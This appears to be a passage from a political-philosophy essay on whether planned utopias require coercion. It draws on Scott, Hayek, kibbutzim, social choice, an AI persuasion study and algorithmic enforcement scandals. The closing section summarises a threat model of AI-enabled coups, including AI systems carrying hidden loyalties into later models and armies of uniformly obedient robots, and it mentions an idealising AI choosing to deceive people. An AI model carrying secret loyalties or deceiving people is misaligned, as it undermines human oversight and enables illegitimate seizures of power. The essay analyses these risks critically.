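- Civil society was too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule.

Scott does not think records and ambitious plans are enough to cause a disaster. For example, a welfare state needs detailed records to pay pensions, and an architect can design an ideal city without forcing anyone to live in it.

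One of his main examples is Tanzania. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered peasants to move into villages where they could share schools, clinics and farm work. At first he said the moves must be voluntary, but too few people moved, and in 1973 he made living in a village compulsory. Over the next three years, officials moved at least five million people, in some places burning their old houses so they could not go back. Many of the new villages were too far from good fields, and harvests suffered.

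This is close to what Popper expected. Nyerere had sincerely rejected force, but he turned to it when people did not choose the ideal. He did not have to worry about losing an election over this, because Tanzania had been a one-party state since 1965. His government did not, however, kill peasants in large numbers as Stalin's had, so similar schemes under authoritarian governments can differ greatly in how violent they are.

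Scott's evidence is suggestive, but he chose schemes that had failed and did not systematically compare them with equally ambitious schemes in democracies. A free country can also mistreat people who have little power to resist. Sweden, which had free elections and an ideal of the nation as a "people's home", sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s. Most were women, and many agreed only under pressure. Scott's conditions probably explain disasters that affect most of a population better than they explain harm to a minority whom other voters ignore.

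The carpenter's city is already legible to its computer. If Scott is right, the risk of repression there depends largely on whether residents can still organise against the computer's decisions.

### Comparing countries

Hayek's argument applies to state planning whether or not the planners have utopian aims, so researchers can test it on far more countries than an argument about utopian aims alone. If he was right, no country should be able to combine a state-run economy with political freedom for long.

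*Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom* (Lawson and Clark, 2010) used data on up to 123 countries, going back to 1970, and found relatively few with high political freedom but without high economic freedom. Such cases became rarer over time. But indexes of economic freedom usually measure much more than planning, including trade barriers, inflation and how well the courts protect property. Courts that protect property may also protect newspapers, so good courts could explain part of the pattern, whether or not the state owns the factories.

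Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024), in *You have nothing to lose but your chains?*, used a measure closer to what Hayek had in mind. They compared state ownership of the economy with political civil liberties, using expert ratings of countries from the Varieties of Democracy database. The only exceptions they found to Hayek's rule were temporary, in places such as Belarus and Ukraine during transitions. They concluded that private property is necessary for democracy.

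Those exceptions fit Hayek's view fairly well. Belarus elected Alexander Lukashenko in 1994, and he kept much of industry in state hands while suppressing the opposition. Ukraine privatised more and remained freer. But two countries that had just left the collapsing Soviet Union are not much evidence, and Lukashenko might have suppressed the opposition even if he had privatised industry.

*Hayek's Slippery Slope, the Stability of the Mixed Economy* (Alves and Meadowcroft, 2014) tested a different part of Hayek's argument, that state control tends to keep growing until freedom disappears. It examined government spending in ten Western countries since 1920. The table shows spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP) for five of them, and the average for all ten.

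| Country | 1920 | 1960 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 27.6 | 34.6 | 46.1 | 56.2 |
| Germany | 25.0 | 32.4 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| Sweden | 10.9 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 54.5 |
| United Kingdom | 26.2 | 32.2 | 43.0 | 51.0 |
| United States | 12.1 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 42.2 |
| Average of all ten | 18.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 49.5 |

By 2010, six of the ten governments were spending more than half of GDP, close to the German share in 1928 that had alarmed Hayek. Yet in 2011 all ten had the best possible scores for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries. Their average score for economic freedom, on a ten-point scale, rose from 6.4 in 1980 to 7.4 in 2009.

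Alves and Meadowcroft explain this by rent-seeking, the use of politics to gain wealth at other people's expense. When the state is small, the first groups to lobby for subsidies can gain a great deal at little cost to each taxpayer, so the state grows. Once it spends half of GDP, more groups are competing for what is left and further lobbying pays less. The state then grows more slowly, and the economy settles somewhere between a free market and full state control.

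This is good evidence that a large welfare state need not become a tyranny. It is much weaker evidence about central planning, because a lot of the spending goes to pensions and benefits, which people can use as they like. Alves and Meadowcroft also define a mixed economy as one that respects basic political rights. This definition makes mixed economies look more stable than they are, because one that became a dictatorship would no longer count as mixed.

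They also looked at thirteen countries that were communist or had been until about 1990. By 2011, Freedom House rated ten of them as free. China's economic freedom score had risen from 5.3 in 1995 to 6.2 in 2009, but its political rating was still close to the worst possible. Markets can therefore grow a good deal without bringing political freedom. Pinochet's government in Chile is a more violent example. It freed prices and sold state firms, and it killed or disappeared about 3,000 people.

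### Which came first, the planning or the dictatorship?

Planning may destroy freedom, which would explain why there are no free countries with fully planned economies. But rulers who have already destroyed freedom may then introduce planning (reverse causation). A war or revolution might also lead to both planning and the loss of freedom.

In the best-known cases, dictatorship came before full planning. The Bolsheviks seized power in 1917 and dispersed an elected assembly in January 1918. They nationalised large-scale industry later that year but did not start their first five-year plan until 1928. The Chinese Communists won a civil war in 1949 and started their first five-year plan in 1953. Most of Eastern Europe adopted the system under Soviet pressure, so those countries are closer to one case than to half a dozen independent ones. Alves and Meadowcroft note that most totalitarian regimes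 arose through sudden seizures of power rather than gradual growth of the state.

Dictators have good reasons to want a planned economy, since it gives them the power over workers that Hayek feared. They can also take over farms and shops without asking voters. Even if planning did not create a dictatorship, it might strengthen it, since a dictatorship that controls all the food, housing and printing paper is harder to oppose than one that controls only the army.

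Elected governments have had less opportunity to try full planning. Where many people own farms, shops or houses, a party that promised to take over the whole economy would frighten many of its own voters. Courts and second chambers can delay such a programme, and the party may lose an election before it finishes. Neither Britain nor India shows what happens when the state runs everything. Britain's post-war Labour government had nationalised only some industries when it lost office in 1951. India began five-year plans the same year and has remained a democracy apart from the emergency of 1975–77, but it left farming and much of industry in private hands.

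Even a few real attempts would not settle the question. Suppose a democracy that adopted full planning had an even chance of staying free. If three tried it independently, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three would lose their freedom.

### Communes and kibbutzim

Small voluntary communities offer a different test because they show what happens to a utopia that has no army to force people to stay.

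Most utopian communes have not lasted long. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 nineteenth-century American communes and found that 39 per cent of the religious ones were still going after twenty years, but only 6 per cent of the secular ones. New Harmony, which Robert Owen founded in Indiana in 1825, fell apart in about two years. Fourier's ideas for a society without coercion may have been coherent, but most of the more than two dozen communities that Americans based on them in the 1840s closed within a few years. Lack of money was often as much of a problem as disagreement.

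Sosis and Eric Bressler later examined 83 communes and counted the sacrifices they required, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices lasted longer, but secular ones did not. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter had earlier compared nine long-lived American communities with 21 that failed sooner. The long-lived ones tended to ask more of their members and make it harder to leave. The Harmony Society, a German religious community in Indiana, burned its record of each family's contributions, which made it harder for anyone who left to claim a share.

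A lasting utopia may need strong pressure to conform, even if it does not need force. The Shakers, who have survived for more than two centuries, gave up sex and private property, which hardly any government has demanded of its citizens. But their members chose those rules, and strict rules may work partly by keeping out people who are not committed. Strictness alone does not seem to hold a group together, since it did not help the secular communes.

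The kibbutzim have done much better than most secular communes. The first dates from around 1910, and by the 2010s about 270 kibbutzim had well over 100,000 residents in total. For decades, most kibbutzim shared income equally among their members, whatever work they did. This gave skilled members, such as engineers, a reason to leave and could attract people who wanted to avoid work. According to the economist Ran Abramitzky, the kibbutzim dealt with this by screening applicants, and because members lived and worked together, everyone soon knew who was not doing their share.

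Members who left also could not take a share of the common property with them, which in Nozick's framework is a cost of leaving. This cost helped a kibbutz keep an engineer who could have earned more in Tel Aviv. But no founder could use that pressure to enrich himself, because the members elected their officials and voted on important decisions.

A debt crisis in the 1980s made the common property less valuable, so members had less to lose by leaving. From the 1990s many kibbutzim, especially poorer ones, began to pay members different amounts for different work. Most have now given up full equality. They had kept close to the original ideal for two or three generations without force, and when enough members wanted something else, they changed the rules by vote, which Popper's blueprint utopian could not have allowed.

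However, only a small minority of Israelis ever wanted to live in a kibbutz, and Zionist organisations and the state helped the kibbutzim with land and money. Some also stand on land from which Palestinian Arabs fled or were expelled in 1948, the kind of harm to outsiders that Sargent warned about.

### What imagining a utopia does to people

Psychologists have tested how thinking about an ideal society affects people who have no power to impose one. In experiments that Fernando and colleagues published in 2018, participants who described the best society they could hope for became less satisfied with their own society than a comparison group and more willing to take part in it as active citizens. The effects were stronger when participants imagined the ideal before comparing it with reality. The opposite order made no significant difference.

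The kind of utopia also matters. In a later study, Fernando and colleagues compared a "green" utopia, in which people share resources and protect the environment, with a science-fiction utopia in which technology provides unlimited resources. Only the green version made people more willing to take part in society. The science-fiction version is much like Banks's Culture, so the result is a small problem for Banks, who thought planning needed the participation of ordinary citizens.

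In another experiment, published in 2022, Badaan and colleagues had people read an article about either a utopian society or their present one. The utopian article made readers more hopeful. Hope was linked to greater willingness to act together for change, but also to greater acceptance of the existing system. The researchers suspect the second link arose partly because some of their questions about hope overlapped with those about the system.

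None of these experiments suggests that imagining a utopia makes people want to coerce others, but they were not designed to test this. They measured hope, satisfaction and intentions to take part, and what people intend can differ from what they do. To test Kolakowski's argument better, researchers could ask people to describe an ideal society, tell half of them that experts had proved it to be the only right one, and then ask everyone what the government should do with people who refused to live in it.

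## Whether one plan can serve people who disagree about the good life

Popper and Hayek both saw that even a planner who knew every fact about the city would have to decide whose idea of a good life to follow. Most other disputes about planning concern facts, such as how much a computer can find out or how rulers behave once they have power. The dispute over whose idea to follow divides the two sides most deeply because it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

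### Three plans and no winner

Suppose the carpenter's city has a surplus to spend, and its computer has drawn up three plans. Plan A shortens the working day, plan B builds larger flats and plan C improves the hospitals. The city can afford only one of them, and the residents rank them like this:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | A | B | C |
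| 33% | B | C | A |
| 32% | C | A | B |

Plan A beats plan B by 67 to 33 and B beats C by 68 to 32, but C beats A by 65 to 35. Whichever plan the computer picks, about two-thirds of the residents would prefer one particular alternative.

Nicolas de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It arises in the example even though no resident is badly informed, each has a consistent ranking, and the computer has all the rankings.

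The city could hold the vote in two rounds, but then whoever sets the order decides which plan wins. If the first round is A against B, C wins the second. If it is B against C, A wins, and if it is C against A, B wins. The Borda count instead gives a plan two points for every first-place vote and one for every second-place vote. For every hundred residents, A gets 102 points, B 101 and C 97, so A wins. But if B then turned out to be too expensive, the choice would be between A and C, and residents prefer C by 65 to 35, even though the count ranked A higher.

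No better way of counting rankings will solve this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy five conditions at once, though all five seem reasonable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. The conditions include respecting unanimous preferences, not letting one person dictate the result, and comparing two options only by how people rank those two, according to the encyclopedia's *Arrow's Theorem*. The Borda count violates the last of these.

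The economist Amartya Sen drew a more hopeful conclusion. He thought Arrow's result showed that rankings contain too little information, and that a planner may also consider how well off people would be. Suppose the computer can measure this on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Group | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (A, B, C) | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 33% (B, C, A) | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 32% (C, A, B) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
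| Average | 6.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Worst-off group | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The extra information helps, since B now looks worst both on average and for the group that fares worst. But A has the highest average, while C does the most for the worst-off group. Somebody has to decide which of these matters more and what the scale should measure.

So computation does not remove the choice between ends, but it can sometimes make the choice less stark. The computer might find a plan D that shortens the day a little and adds some flats and some hospital beds. If every group ranks D second, D beats A by 65 to 35, B by 67 to 33 and C by 68 to 32. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues more generally that describing the options in finer detail can reveal some that are better by every value people hold, so disagreement about values need not prevent a decision. Computers should be good at searching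 for such plans, but they may not exist, especially when the question is yes or no, such as whether shops may open on the Sabbath.

The example also gives no reason to think force must follow. Unless the founders make the choice permanent, the losers in this city have a particularly good reason to be patient, because a majority already favors replacing whatever wins.

### Living apart

The city could avoid choosing by splitting into three towns, each with its own plan, as in Nozick's framework. If Berlin was right that no single ranking of goods is correct for everyone, this seems the natural solution.

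But people who disagree about the good life often want or need to live together. The carpenter may rank the short working day first while her mother, who is ill, ranks the hospitals first. They would have to separate, or one would have to live under the other's plan. Some goods also need a large population. If a heart unit needs a population of 300,000, a city of 600,000 can support one, but three separate towns of 200,000 would have to share one and bargain again over who pays for it and where it goes.

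Separation still works well for things people can do in small groups, such as worship or shared meals, and it leaves far fewer questions for everyone to settle together.

### Enough for everyone

If the city were much richer, it could shorten the day, enlarge the flats and improve the hospitals all at once. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) gives the simplest case, in which two people each want an apple. They may well quarrel if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. With enough resources, it suggests, groups could live side by side without ever resolving their disagreements.

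Abundance does not help with status, however. If a hundred carpenters each want to be among the city's ten best, ninety will be disappointed no matter how much timber they have. A partial remedy is to have many kinds of success, so that someone who will never be a great carpenter can be an admired gardener. This works only if people care about different kinds of success, and a government can hardly arrange that, though it can encourage it.

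Residents can also disagree about shared space. One wants church bells in the square every morning and another wants quiet. The city can build each of them a square, but that doesn't resolve the conflict if both love the old one.

The most serious problem is that people also care about how others live. Suppose a resident believes it is wrong to keep hens in cages. The city can give her all the free-range eggs she wants and a whole district without cages, but she will still object to how hens are treated in the next district. The same goes for how parents may treat their children and how courts may punish criminals. The two sides can't each have their own rule, because the rule is about how a third party is treated. Even a rich city needs a common decision on such questions, and it may have to enforce that decision against people who sincerely reject it.

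### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps people disagree mainly because they know too little. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without really helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should begin from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and that it should act only where those wishes agree.

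He suggests three measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wish is.
- *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now.

The distance is short if the carpenter would agree to the laundry as soon as she heard that the hospitals had no clean sheets, medium if she would agree only after years of education and argument, and long if she could not understand the wish.

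A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement here does not mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Later in the essay he took these rules out of the machine's starting design, because they could make a bad design too hard to replace. He thought the machine should first work out what kind of system people would want, which might be a constitution or something else entirely.

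Better information could settle the vote among the three plans. Suppose half of those who rank them B, C, A learn that most of their illness comes from overwork, and therefore prefer the short day to better hospitals. C then loses its majority over A, and A beats both other plans. But if the residents would keep their rankings even after learning everything, their wishes would still conflict, and the machine would have no shared wish to act on.

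Several critics doubt that Yudkowsky's machine would find much agreement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) does not find it useful to suppose that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) identifies the same assumption, that something "true and deep" is waiting to be found. *Positive Alignment* (2026) prefers to work with many people pursuing many goals, without assuming that these lead to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this. He thought a grand unifying moral theory was unlikely, and he wanted the machine to stop, visibly and safely, if human wishes proved too chaotic to predict. If the critics are right, his machine would do little harm, but the city would still need another way to choose between A, B and C.

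I find a different objection more troubling, and it applies even if the predictions are correct.

 

The carpenter may hear every argument for the laundry and still say no, while the machine predicts that a wiser version of her would say yes. Even if the prediction is right, she has not consented. Yudkowsky thinks a refusal like this settles the matter between human beings, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a man's real wishes while the man protests. He holds that different precautions apply to machines, partly because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling. A machine might have neither fault, but it would still be sending the carpenter to the laundry against her will, and she cannot check whether it has those faults.

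Yudkowsky could answer that most people want to run their own lives, and that the machine would take this wish into account too. He hoped for a small set of background rules that people could understand, with no attempt to perfect every detail of their lives. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the machine. These would protect people if the result included them, but most depend on what the machine concludes. *Position* (2026) points out that if the machine concluded that an idealised humanity would endorse some kindly deception, it would deceive people. *Position* would rule out dishonesty whatever people's idealised wishes turned out to be.

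Yudkowsky also asks why the machine should not grant each person's wishes separately, which would avoid what he calls a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He accepts this as a possible final arrangement but thinks some collective decisions must come first. Otherwise the programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. A six-month-old baby, for example, may have no wish to grow into an adult.

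### Changing what people want

A ruler could also end the disagreement by producing people who agree. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the World State grows children in bottles, sorts them into castes and trains them from infancy, partly with recordings played while they sleep, to like the work they will do, so it doesn't need to force them to do it. The drug soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. One of the rulers describes an experiment that settled an island only with Alphas, the most intelligent caste. Nobody wanted the dull jobs, and the experiment ended in civil war.

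The psychologist B. F. Skinner meant the community in his novel *Walden Two* (1948) to be attractive. About a thousand people live there, and adults join by choice and may leave. Unpleasant jobs earn more credit per hour, so someone who cleans sewers works a shorter day than someone who tends flowers, and no one has to be ordered to do either job. The community's founder, Frazier, relies on rewards instead of punishment and trains children from an early age to control envy and frustration. He believes people can feel free while doing what the planners designed them to want.

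Skinner's best argument is that something always shapes what people want. Parents, advertisers and accidents of birth already do it, often badly, so it seems odd to object only when somebody does it carefully and for the child's benefit. But parents and advertisers teach different things, and a child who dislikes what one taught her can draw on what she learned from another. A single designer can leave her without that alternative. Members of Walden Two may dispute a rule with the managers and appeal to the planners, whom they do not elect, but they may not argue about the rules with other members, so a member who has doubts may never find out that her neighbours share them.

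Neither novel is evidence that such conditioning would work. Huxley's rulers still exile people whose training has failed, and their police break up a riot by spraying soma.

### How well machines persuade

A ruler might not need to grow people in bottles or give them a special childhood if a machine could persuade them as adults. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026, reports four experiments on how well current AI systems do this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

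In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

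| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to members of the various human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

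The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When restricted to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

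In the city, 65 per cent prefer C to A. Very roughly, if a machine converted 48 per cent of C's supporters, A would win by 66 to 34. If only a seventh of those converts kept their new view, C would lead again within the year, by about 61 to 39. A ruler who relied on persuasion would therefore have to keep persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Their participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so a lifetime under a persuasive ruler could have quite different effects.

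### When agreement stops being consent

The AI in these experiments mostly gave people information, which looks like persuasion rather than manipulation. People can still give valid consent after being persuaded by a cleverer speaker. Otherwise, patients could not consent to treatment on a doctor's advice.

But Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Someone who agrees because of 37 claims she can't assess has been given reasons, but she has made little use of her own judgment.

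One useful test of a voter's agreement is whether the machine could also have persuaded her to agree to the opposite. If it could talk her into plan A this week and plan C next week, her agreement reflects the machine's skill far more than the merits of the plans. The experiments do not show whether a machine could do this, because the persuaders argued only for proposals that the debaters had chosen as easy to defend. Competition would help, because a voter who hears a skilled machine argue each side can judge the plans much better than one who hears only the ruler's machine.

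If a machine won't stop arguing with someone until she agrees, her agreement is closer to surrender than to consent. This is clearest when the machine also assigns people's jobs. Consent to a plan therefore seems to require that people can find out who is speaking, check the claims, hear opponents and say no without immediately being asked again. A ruler could meet these conditions, but only by accepting that some people will continue to disagree.

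### Would a single ruler stop moral learning?

Continuing disagreement about the good life may be useful, because it is one way people discover they were wrong. Often the people who suffered from a cruel practice complained first, others argued about it, and some places tried doing without it. A single ruler with one plan might cut this process short.

In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) extends Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to ethics, although he writes about software companies, not governments. A programmer may know that a system keeps people's data for 72 hours after they delete it, while a manager knows that some users are vulnerable. Neither sees the danger, because seeing it requires both facts. A wrong done to a customer also produces no signal like the price increase that follows a shortage of steel.

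Gogoll adds two more obstacles. People may have the facts but see them as purely technical, and when someone does see a moral problem, colleagues may discount their opinion because ethics is not their job. In his numerical example, a decision raises ten ethical issues. Six are visible to somebody in the company, three are recognised as ethical, and one affects the decision.

In the city, this gives some support to the fear about a single ruler. The carpenter knows that the laundry's manager humiliates the new workers, but if the computer records only hours, output and vacancies, it will list the laundry as a success. A neighbouring city that asked workers how their managers treated them might notice this kind of abuse, and people could then compare the two cities. If one ruler governed every city, problems that its categories left out would go unrecorded in all of them.

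But Gogoll's argument does not show that many rulers would do better than one. He says that handing decisions to people on the spot is not enough, because they may lack the ideas to recognise a wrong or the standing to make others listen. Ten independent cities could all overlook the same cruelty. A machine might be better than a company at connecting a fact known in one office with a fact known in another. A single ruler that cared about its mistakes could fund critics and let districts experiment. And public argument could deteriorate even without a single ruler, if persuasive machines did most of the arguing.

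Yudkowsky hoped a machine could work out in advance what people would come to regret. But he also thought people would have to settle some moral questions by making the decision, because no answer exists for a machine to predict until they do. If the choice between longer evenings and better hospitals is such a question, the residents may need to live under plan A for some years before they know what they think of it, and they will learn little if the founders have forbidden them to change their minds.

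## Whether machine enforcement reduces repression or removes a check on it

Founders who forbid people to change the plan need someone or something to enforce it. Suppose the carpenter refuses to go to the laundry, and her neighbours block a street in support. If people enforce the plan, a clerk stops her food allowance and police officers clear the street. If machines enforce it, software stops the allowance and cameras identify the neighbours, whose travel passes no longer work the next morning.

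Some people expect machines to make enforcement milder. A police officer may panic, enjoy hurting people or let a relative go, while software applies the same rule to everyone. Software may also detect a protest early enough for officials to prevent it with a few phone calls, without anyone getting hurt. Others expect machines to make repression easier. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom could refuse an order. A ruler with machines to do this work would no longer need their agreement.

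Machine enforcement could both reduce repression and remove a check on it. Automating a police force removes officers who would beat protesters, but also officers who would refuse to shoot them. Almost all the evidence on which effect is larger comes from machines that serve human rulers, and it applies much less to a machine that rules.

### Rules without cruelty

The best evidence that machine enforcement reduces repression concerns bail. In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of New York City judges, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a program to predict which defendants would miss their court dates, then simulated basing the decisions on its predictions. They estimated that this could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent without any more missed court dates. The judges were inconsistent, and many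 people went to jail as a result.

But the program could also have jailed as many people as the judges did and cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent. Somebody has to choose between these uses, and a harsh government could choose to keep jailing as many people. The result also comes from a simulation, so it leaves out whatever happens when officials start to rely on such a program.

In Australia, an automated scheme enforced a rule that was itself wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The system compared the yearly income in a person's tax office records with the income she had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two did not match, she received a letter asking her to explain. If she did not answer, or could not find payslips that might be several years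 old, the system divided her yearly income evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

Suppose the carpenter had no work for half the year, claimed benefits and truthfully reported earning nothing. In the other half she earned A$26,000. The system would spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, count A$1,000 as earned in each fortnight she was out of work, and bill her for repayment.

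A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The royal commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

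People could appeal, first to the department and then to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging someone's income could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings, but it left the system unchanged. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most people with the same kind of debt never heard about the successful appeals.

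Most of the fault lay with people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging incomes like this would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not say so. The arithmetic was simple enough to do on paper, but automation allowed it to be applied on a much larger scale. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious cases a year themselves, often by contacting employers. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters in a week.

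It also made the staff's objections easier to ignore. In 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, sent its head a detailed account of what was going wrong. The scheme continued, but doubts like hers might have slowed it down if the department had needed compliance officers to approve each debt.

### Officials who did not refuse

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a reason not to expect too much of human officials. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and for more than a decade it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a program that gave applications a risk score. An official then checked those with the highest scores, without being told why the program had picked them. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found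 this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

Officials decided what happened after the program flagged a parent. Under the rule they applied, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. They often refused a payment plan to anyone they accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Many of the victims had never been flagged by the program. In a case that began in 2014, a team that suspected a childminding agency of fraud stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it.

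Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 people as victims. The parents had the right to object and to go to court, but the tax authority withheld documents from them, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee found that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed. The government resigned the following month.

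In this case, people handled almost every step at which someone could have refused, and most of them followed the rule. One exception was Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, who wrote in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice.

So both scandals show that removing malice from enforcement is not enough, because a rule can ruin people even when whoever applies it bears them no ill will. They don't show that computers are crueller than officials. The schemes ended because people could embarrass both governments in the press, sue them, investigate them and vote them out. The carpenter's city would lack most of these remedies because it has made its computer's decisions final.

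### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In a dictatorship, the people an automated system identifies may be protesters. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control them. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for facial-recognition systems bought by the police and other security agencies.

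When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been responding to it.

It is harder to find out whether the systems work. Police buy them where they expect trouble, so places with more AI might have more protests even if the AI prevents some. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues identified weather conditions that make a local protest more likely when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, then checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where the police already had more AI.

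These conditions raised unrest less where police had more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in these conditions raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the same increase raised unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less. This estimate is not very precise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it passes only a lenient statistical test. The reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, nor did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments.

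The study gives some support to both views of machine enforcement. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. If there are fewer protests and fewer officers to break them up, there may be less violence, but there are also fewer officers who could limit repression by refusing orders.

But Beraja and colleagues counted unrest, not how many people the police beat or arrested. A square may be empty because the police no longer need force, or because everyone knows the cameras will recognise them. In the second case, the state dominates people more, though its coercion is harder to see. Protest is also one of the few ways people without a vote can tell their rulers that a policy is hurting them, so preventing it removes a check on those rulers.

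The researchers think AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, though they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Companies that won security contracts after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments could buy their products.

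### Soldiers who can say no

No government has yet replaced its army and civil service with machines. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen if one did. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. These people all have some power because they can stop doing this work.

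Refusal to carry out orders has sometimes been decisive. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Refusal achieved less in 1973, when the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him. In other cases enforcers have obeyed, as Stalin's secret police did when they carried out the mass arrests of 1937. Automation would therefore remove a check that often fails but has mattered most when few others remained.

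Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might have its systems design later ones with the same hidden loyalty, until some of them end up in the army.
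- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's machines.

After such a coup, a general strike might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him.

The danger is partly that copies of one program behave alike. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them obey is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. If 100 robots run the same software, and that software has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 98 per cent. Real soldiers watch one another, so 13 per cent is too low for an army in which nobody wants to be first to disobey, but some of the difference would remain.

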